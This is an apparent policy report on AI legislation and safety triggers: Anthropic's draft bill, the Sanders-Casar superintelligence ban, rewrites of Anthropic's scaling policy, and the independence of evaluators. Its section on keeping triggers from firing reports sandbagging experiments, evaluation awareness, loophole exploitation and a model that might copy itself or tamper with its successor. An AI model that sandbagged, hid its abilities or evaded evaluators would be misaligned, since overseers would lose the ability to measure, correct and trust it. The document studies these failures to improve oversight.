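Anthropic's draft bill would let the government intervene only much later. Politico reported on it on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls.

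Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department. To suspend the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The bill would forbid every other part of the government to halt the model's development, release or internal use.

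Anthropic recently went through a faster procedure. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export restrictions led the company to cut off access to two models on 12 June, and it restored access on 1 July. A hearing before a judge would give a developer some protection against an arbitrary order. That is a reasonable aim, since suspending a model that many businesses use does a lot of damage if the alarm is false.

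The bill's figure of fifty deaths is definite, but evaluators would also have to estimate a probability and a date, and the published accounts of the draft give no minimum probability. Suppose experts thought a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster within five years that would kill ten million people. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, but a judge would probably not call the risk imminent. An even chance of an attack next month that kills 40 people is certainly imminent, but the toll is too low. Fears about superintelligence are much more like the first case.

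The harm test also leaves out automated AI research, one of four risk categories in the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), the June policy paper on which Anthropic based the draft bill. A developer whose models had doubled the pace of progress would report this under the framework, but the doubling alone would not be grounds for suspension under the bill's harm test.

For these reasons, the harm test would be a poor trigger for a superintelligence plan. If "imminent" meant within three months, a developer that needed ten months to plan would finish seven months after the disaster. The test might also not be met before the disaster happened. As Baker Botts notes, the incidents leading developers recently disclosed did not cause widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. That doesn't prove the risk was low, but a judge would have had little evidence to rely on.

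The rest of the bill is more useful for planning because it would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents even if no one had found an imminent risk. In Anthropic's framework, these duties apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would close the gap in SB 53's revenue test. Congress could add a superintelligence plan to these duties and keep the harm test for emergencies.

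### Who pays the evaluators

A developer could influence the harm test through its choice of evaluator. The draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired again does have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic had already warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators for rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund.

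The framework would also have given the government more reasons to act. An agency could seek a remedy if a developer hadn't published its reports, or if the evaluator had too little time or access for a proper evaluation. These failures are much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe, and they come earlier. Similar grounds would also suit a planning duty, because a court can easily establish that a plan is missing.

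State law is another point of dispute. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States might then be unable to require a superintelligence plan. Six weeks after Politico's report, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Zvi strongly agrees. Anthropic would presumably have to change its draft to match Amodei's position.

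Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had gone. He still considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, so lawmakers may end up using Anthropic's text as material for a law of their own.

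### The ban and its definitions

Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, and they changed their definition of what it would cover. The broad definition given earlier, under which matching humans is enough, comes from the summary they released on 3 September. It also included AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By the time they introduced the bill on 23 September, this definition was narrower. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The alternative definition, for systems able to disempower humanity, now also covered those able to destroy it.

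The change matters because the September summary might have banned a model already on the market. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals humans across most intellectual work. If Brockman was right, Astra matched people across a broad range of tasks and met the summary's definition.

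That argument is harder to make under the narrower wording, but still possible. Astra beats most people at programming and mathematics, but in the tests at Epoch AI described earlier, even newer models fell short of what the organization expects of an employee. Whether a model exceeds humans in "most" domains depends on how someone divides human thought into domains and which humans they compare the model with. With prison sentences at stake, developers would take these questions to court. American courts can also refuse to enforce a criminal law so vague that people can't tell what it prohibits.

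Proving that a system can disempower humanity would be even harder, because nobody can safely test this. The bill partly avoids this difficulty by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar has said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

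These precursors are close to the capability triggers in company frameworks, but under this proposal they would lead to a ban instead of stronger safeguards. Some existing models may already have them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had likely crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and models have deceived their testers. Unless the final law set precise levels for these capabilities, it could prohibit much of what developers now sell.

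### The pause and the penalties

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause in the House bill would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that wasn't already public.

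Afterwards, developers would need approval to deploy advanced models and would have to submit "pre-development plans" to the department. These are the closest thing to a mandatory safety plan in any of the three proposals, since developers would have to submit them before training and a regulator could refuse permission. But because the bill bans superintelligence, each plan would have to explain how the developer would recognise that a model was approaching the bill's definition of it and stop in time. A developer that expected Congress to lift the ban one day would still need a plan for building superintelligence safely.

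Company decision-makers who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Standard adds that some people could be barred from the AI industry for 10 years.

The pause would apply far earlier than the other two proposals, because developers began to pass 10^25 operations with GPT-4. Developers could get around it by distilling a smaller model below the threshold or by putting more inference compute into a model they had already released. They could also move training abroad, which is why the sponsors want international agreements and export controls. Because the penalties depend on recklessness, managers might avoid commissioning tests that could reveal a precursor.

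### The case for a ban and against it

Casar argues that leaving safety to voluntary commitments, with each company choosing its own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and accuses the companies of not taking meaningful steps to back them up. The bill has supporters inside the industry. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

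In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, writes that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but he opposes a permanent ban that binds only the United States. He has called for an AI agency since 2023. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

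Amodei's objection to a pause also concerns other countries. Zvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. If not, China can't be his whole reason for objecting, and he should explain why he is so confident that developers can build these systems safely. A published superintelligence plan would be a good place to do so.

The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee and the House version, H.R. 10538, to the Oversight Committee. Both were still in committee in November. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce the bill again. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the party to put the pause,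 regulation and the ban at the top of its agenda. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

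## How developers and models can keep a trigger from firing

A low test score can mean that the model is weak, that the testers failed to bring out what it can do, or that the model held back. The score should keep the trigger from firing only in the first case. Compute and spending thresholds avoid this problem because an accountant can count chips and dollars without the model's cooperation. The triggers for biology, cyber, AI research and task length depend at least partly on tests. Developers usually run those tests, choose which models to test, and write the thresholds.

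### Weak tests and late tests

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capabilities. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

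Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on how many attempts it gets at each task. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If the threshold is 50 percent, the model would cross it with ten attempts but not with one. Allowing ten attempts is the better measure when a user could tell which one had worked, as with most cyberattacks.

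The "cannot rule out" rule suggested for biology deters small tests but doesn't solve the problem of weak elicitation, which moves the whole confidence interval down. If the developer ran 400 such tasks with one attempt each and the model scored 20 percent, the 95 percent interval would be about 16 to 24 percent, which seems to rule out 50 percent. A law that used the rule would also need a minimum standard for elicitation (the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget), and a regulator would have to raise it as techniques improved.

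Anthropic's 2024 review also found that the company had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. The company responded by extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the longer interval could. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. If a developer's best model was at 40 percent of a threshold at one test, its best model at the next test would be at 67 percent on the old schedule and 113 percent on the new one, by which time the threshold would already have been passed.

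Testing the wrong version of a model can also keep a trigger from firing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have used the model internally for months, and in that time a model with bad goals could have set up an unauthorised copy of itself or tampered with its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as an example. It argues that testing the final version could not have caught that problem because the problem arose much earlier in development.

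This gap matters more for a superintelligence plan than for most safety duties, because a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) partly closes it. The company's regular risk reports must cover any internal model that it has determined could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, from misalignment or automated research. These include, at a minimum, any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days, but that period starts only when the company decides that the model qualifies.

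### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

A developer that writes its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but even these can matter. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

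Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. According to GovAI, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but moved tougher future ones, such as protecting model weights from state-level attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, whose if-then commitments were the model for such policies, led the rewrite.

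Anthropic also raised its next threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, as GovAI notes, a model would have met the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The new threshold was two years of AI progress in one, which had previously defined the level above. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold. The change therefore removed the duty that Anthropic was closest to triggering. The timing doesn't prove that the company was avoiding that duty, since it presumably spent much longer than two weeks rewriting the policy.

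Anthropic gave its reasons in a post published with the new version. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would be a clear signal to governments and other companies, but it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. And it thought one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research institute RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

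Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a company faces consequences for walking back its promises, even if it has a strong reason and the promises were never hard commitments. GovAI's two reviewers were also rather negative at first. They worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy a model that posed unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A pause would also have alarmed the public in a way that a report admitting high risk will not.

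On reflection they became more positive. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Another of Anthropic's reasons, as GovAI reports it, holds the most useful lesson for legislators. Under the old policy, declaring a threshold crossed would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Any developer that judges its own models would have the same incentive. The more burdensome a trigger's consequences are, the greater the pressure on the people who measure whether it has been met. Writing a plan is less burdensome than those safeguards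 or a pause, so requiring one should distort the measurement less.

Part of the old pledge survives conditionally. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay will last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, this may not apply often.

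Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A legal threshold would be harder for the company to change. A law could let regulators update the threshold only after, say, 90 days' notice, and could keep the old threshold in force for any model already in training.

### Models that hold back

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in a test. Evaluation awareness means a model recognises that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, but if it can tell tests from ordinary use, it could hold back only in the tests.

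In a simple 2024 sandbagging experiment, Apollo Research gave models multiplication problems along with documents describing the consequences of a high score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, and 34 percent right when they stated that the developer would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50 percent. The documents made the stakes unusually obvious, so the experiment shows that a model can sandbag but doesn't measure how often models do it in real tests.

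In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that it misbehaved less when it thought so. In one training run, the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the model thought it was being tested.

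A rate like that could stop a trigger from firing. Suppose a model can do 60 percent of the tasks in a test with a threshold of 50 percent. If it recognised the test in 20.6 percent of cases and deliberately failed each time, it would score 0.6 × 0.794 = 47.6 percent. This is a worst case, because nobody has shown that models fail every test they recognise, but a modest amount of sandbagging is enough to keep a model that is just over the threshold from being detected.

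The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tasks is an example of exploiting loopholes. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it found that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how their test was scored. A model that understands the scoring can more easily raise or lower its score, though focusing on the scoring isn't itself sandbagging.

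The investigation was also short of people and time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. If evaluators depend on AI to look for sandbagging, they also have to ask whether that AI is sandbagging too.

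Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning is an imperfect measure of whether it suspects one, because it can suspect a test without writing that down. The count may also become less reliable, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. Evaluators can also compare test scores with ordinary work. If a model regularly helps staff with tasks that it fails in tests, someone should find out why. A model hiding its abilities would have to underperform in ordinary work too to pass this check, and its developer would probably notice. Evaluators can also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps.

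### Evaluators inside the companies

Those checks require access to company records and unreleased models. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the research groups METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

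The terms differ a good deal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR's terms at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cover Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six researchers, for four months |
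| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it |
| Internal access | Company laptops, office space, and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance; if others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
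| Publication | Anthropic can't block it, but may ask for removals in narrow categories | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators at OpenAI can read its internal Slack messages. She thinks talking with employees is important because it reveals what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let credible evaluators in, but concludes the terms don't meet Altman's promise.

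METR's work at OpenAI could still address one of the worst gaps. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It will set its own priorities within the access the two have agreed on. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, notes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

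Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. It allows details of model architecture to be removed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October study. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, because providing it while protecting intellectual property is expensive and inconvenient.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. But delaying a finding that a model has met a trigger would use up warning time, so the evaluator should report it to a regulator immediately, even if the public has to wait.

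Embedded evaluators are the best remedy for weak elicitation, late tests and untested internal models, because they can see what the developer did and repeat it properly. They can also compare a model's test scores with its daily work, which makes sandbagging harder to hide. They can't stop a company from rewriting its threshold, and the company can end the arrangement if it is voluntary.

### Licensed auditors and government testers

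An evaluator with money at stake may overlook a weak test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Nonprofits have a milder version of this problem. METR's *Featured Research* page says Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its work, and an evaluator might worry about losing that support if it criticizes a developer.

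Licensing auditors could stop a developer from choosing the auditor with the easiest test, if the licence included a minimum standard of elicitation. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, supervised by an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry.

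Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and they want the leading developers to reach the second soon. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to achieve the third or fourth. Even then, the auditor would still have to find out whether the model was deceptive.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trustees who supervise Anthropic's public mission can also demand a review. Anthropic's November declaration rested partly on models it had not yet built, so it is debatable whether the first condition is now met. A law should require outside review whenever it is unclear whether a trigger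 has been met.

Government testers don't need the developer's money or goodwill if the law gives them access. The UK's AI Security Institute already runs the same cyber tests on models from several companies with its own computing budgets, so a developer can't lower its score by testing half-heartedly. Government testers could also enforce a threshold that the developer can't rewrite. But they will miss internal models unless developers have to hand those over too, and a model can deliberately underperform on a government's tests as easily as on a company's.

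### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees may know about a skipped test or an undeclared model long before outsiders do. Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, offers more than one recipient for reports, and promises protection from retaliation. If a report concerns the officer who runs the policy, at least one recipient must sit on the board. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted risk reports, and any of them could challenge a misleading public version.

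These are promises by the employer. California's SB 53 adds legal protection, but mainly for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that the company had tested a weaker version of its model might not qualify. A planning law should protect anyone who reports this in good faith, including contractors and embedded evaluators. Whistleblowers can expose deliberately weak testing and hidden models, and can warn the public before a company rewrites its policy, but they can't report sandbagging that nobody has noticed.

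SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Its maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. A fine linked to revenue would deter more. But developers can do most of the gaming described here without lying, for example by running a weak test, believing the result and reporting it accurately.

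Legislators could make penalties more effective by requiring developers to report which version of the model they tested, when, with what tools, and how many attempts they allowed. A developer that ran a weak test would then have to disclose it or lie, and an auditor could check the report. But a penalty doesn't stop a model from sandbagging, and a developer that the model has fooled can truthfully claim good faith. This is a strong reason to keep a compute or spending threshold alongside any capability test, so that at least one trigger doesn't depend on how the model performs on tests.

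## The triggers compared on the record of 2023 to 2026

Most of the triggers examined so far have already fired, or would have if a law had tied a planning duty to them. The table lists the first model or company known to have met each one. The last column shows how long this was before 10 November 2026, when Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met.

| Trigger | First met | By | Basis of the date | Months before 10 November 2026 |
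|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | March 2023 | GPT-4 | Estimated | 44 |
| 10^26 FLOP | February 2025 | Grok 3 | Estimated | 21 |
| Biology: help for novices | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Developer's judgement that it could not rule this out | 18 |
| Cyber: High | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Developer's judgement that it could not rule this out | 9 |
| 16-hour time horizon | 8 May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Measured, at the limit of the test | 6 |
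| Cyber: Critical | 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Developer's judgement, backed by tests | 2 |
| Sustained doubling of AI progress | 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Developer's judgement, based on forecasts | 0 |
| Biology: replacing experts (CB-2) | Not met by the end of November 2026 | None | Developer's judgement | None |

Outsiders measured one of these dates and estimated two. The other five verdicts come from the companies that a duty would bind.

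Several of these dates could reasonably be earlier or later. On the WeirdML benchmark, models passed 16 hours between August and November 2025, before OpenAI treated any model as High in cyber. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the doubling threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the company said so. A regulator who wanted more than doubt about whether a model had dangerous biology capabilities would have waited until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had likely crossed its novice threshold. On all of these readings, models still crossed the compute thresholds first.

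The public also learns of some dates late. According to The Indian Express, METR's study covered three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic declared the doubling in an amended prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements in autumn 2024. Most agreed that a company should publicly disclose when it exceeds a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

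The gaps in the table shrink over time. Models crossed the two compute lines 23 months apart, then reached five more triggers in the next 21 months, three of them in the last six. Part of this is probably AI speeding up, but people also tend to write thresholds for dangers they expect soon, and Karnofsky made this one of his criteria for a good tripwire. Companies that wrote their frameworks at about the same time would therefore have chosen thresholds that models reached at about the same time, even if progress had been steady.

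### The missing end date

Warning time is the time between a trigger and the danger, and the table contains only the triggers. The record so far is consistent with superintelligence arriving in November 2027 or in November 2036. If it arrived in 2027, the 10^25 line would have given 56 months of warning and the doubling 12. If it arrived in 2036, they would have given 164 and 120 months, and critics could fairly call the early triggers false alarms for the models that set them off.

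The nearer date has some support. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She had no part in METR's study and did not see the unredacted version. Zvi writes that the acceleration is running several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Both arguments extrapolate from a short trend measured mostly on tasks computers can check, so they are better evidence that superintelligence within a year is possible than that it is likely.

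A nearer milestone can replace the missing date. As argued in the section on automated research, a developer should be able to show its plan working by the time AI progress doubles. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic also planned to have its new security and monitoring measures in place by then.

The last column of the table shows which triggers came early enough. A plan that takes ten months would have been ready in time if work had started at either compute line or at the novice threshold for biology, but about a month late if work had started at the High threshold for cyber. Only the 10^25 compute line left the two years that some safeguards need.

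### Rating the triggers

In the ratings below, warning time is good if the trigger came at least ten months before the doubling, fair if it came five to ten months before, and poor if it came later. The ratings in the other two columns are rougher, and a reasonable person could change many of them by one grade.

| Trigger | Measurability | Warning time | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Good: developers know the total before they train | Good: 44 months | Fair: a distilled model can stay below it, but its developer has usually trained a bigger one |
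| 10^26 FLOP | Fair: more of the total comes from later stages of training, which are hard to count | Good: 21 months | Poor: a developer could stop just short and rely on inference |
| Biology: novices | Poor: results from trials arrive after newer models have replaced the ones tested | Good: 18 months | Fair: a careless test can't rule out the danger, but the developer decides how much doubt matters |
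| Cyber: High | Fair: testers can run real attacks, but the definition is loose | Fair: 9 months | Fair: governments can run their own tests, but a model can hold back |
| 16-hour time horizon | Poor: there are too few long tasks | Fair: 6 months | Poor: one model's score ran from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating |
| Cyber: Critical | Good: an exploit works or it doesn't, although "many" systems needs a number | Poor: 2 months | Fair: outsiders can rerun an exploit, but a model can hide one |
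| Doubling of AI progress | Poor: estimates run from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on the method | Poor: it is the milestone itself | Poor: the developer holds the evidence |

The doubling trigger does worst, and the people closest to the evidence say they are uncertain about it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as its own about how to combine it. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) said policymakers lacked reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and asked the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop some urgently.

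Anthropic's own accounts have tended to be on the reassuring side, though the poor rating for gaming doesn't mean that it cheated. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR (2026) had also concluded that the February report did not adequately support its case on automated research. That case relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

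A reader's comment on the essay *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* describes a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The comment says Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level colleague within three months. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably. Anthropic then interviewed the five again but not the eleven. Follow-up questions are a sensible way to correct misunderstandings, but if only the employees who said yes or probably are asked, the corrections will mostly move the result towards "not crossed".

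Across the ratings, triggers closer to the danger are generally harder to measure. Checking the 10^25 line takes little more than multiplication, but checking the doubling requires choosing benchmarks and a baseline period, then estimating how fast the models would have improved without AI. Each of these steps brings the measurement closer to what people fear, but also gives competent parties another chance to disagree.

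The Critical trigger is an exception because it is both late and fairly easy to measure. But cyber ability can advance faster than scientific judgement, so the trigger's lateness is weak evidence of how close it is to superintelligence.

The experts in the survey split over compute along similar lines. Some stressed that outsiders can measure and verify it, others that developers can game it and that it soon goes out of date as a measure. They widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable. A much less reliable measure is enough to trigger a duty to write a draft plan.

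### Combining triggers

If no single trigger is good at everything, a law could use several. Suppose it uses three, each with a 70 percent chance of firing in time when the danger is coming and a 10 percent chance of firing when it is not. These odds are invented. Suppose also that the triggers are independent, so whether one fires does not change the odds that the others will.

A rule that acts when any one of the three triggers fires misses the danger only if all three miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. It avoids a false alarm only if none of them fires, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent of the time. The same method gives the rates for the other rules.

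| Rule | Catches the danger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of the three triggers gives fewer missed alarms and fewer false alarms than relying on a single trigger. Whether requiring "any one" is even better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is coming, the "any one" rule avoids a missed alarm in 1.9 percent of cases (0.1 × 18.9 points) compared with "any two", but adds a false alarm in 21.9 percent (0.9 × 24.3 points). It is then worth using if a missed alarm is at least 12 times as bad as a false one.

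That condition is surely met for a planning duty. It is less clearly met for a rule that halts development, where a false alarm does much more harm. Even for that rule, "all three" seems a bad choice, since it would miss the danger about two times in three.

The 97.3 percent figure is too high, though, because real triggers share faults. A model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms could lower its scores in biology, cyber and time horizons, and a developer that tests the wrong version of a model could also get low scores in all three.

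Suppose a shared fault of this kind stops all three triggers from firing in 20 percent of dangerous cases. If each trigger still fires in 70 percent of dangerous cases overall, it must fire in 87.5 percent of the remaining ones (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). The "any one" rule then detects 0.8 × (1 − 0.125^3) = 79.8 percent of dangerous cases. It misses 20.2 percent instead of 2.7 percent, more than seven times as many.

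Adding a fourth test with the same weakness would barely help, because with these figures no number of such tests could catch more than 80 percent. Time horizons and the capability index behind METR's doubling estimate overlap in this way. Naam's rule of thumb converts one into the other, so a law that treated them as separate warnings would almost be counting one warning twice.

It is better to combine triggers that fail for different reasons. A model that deliberately underperforms on a cyber test can't change its developer's spending records, and a developer that hides its spending can't easily lower a cyber score that a government tester obtains on government computers. The share of research led by AI, as judged by an evaluator inside the company, adds a third kind of evidence.

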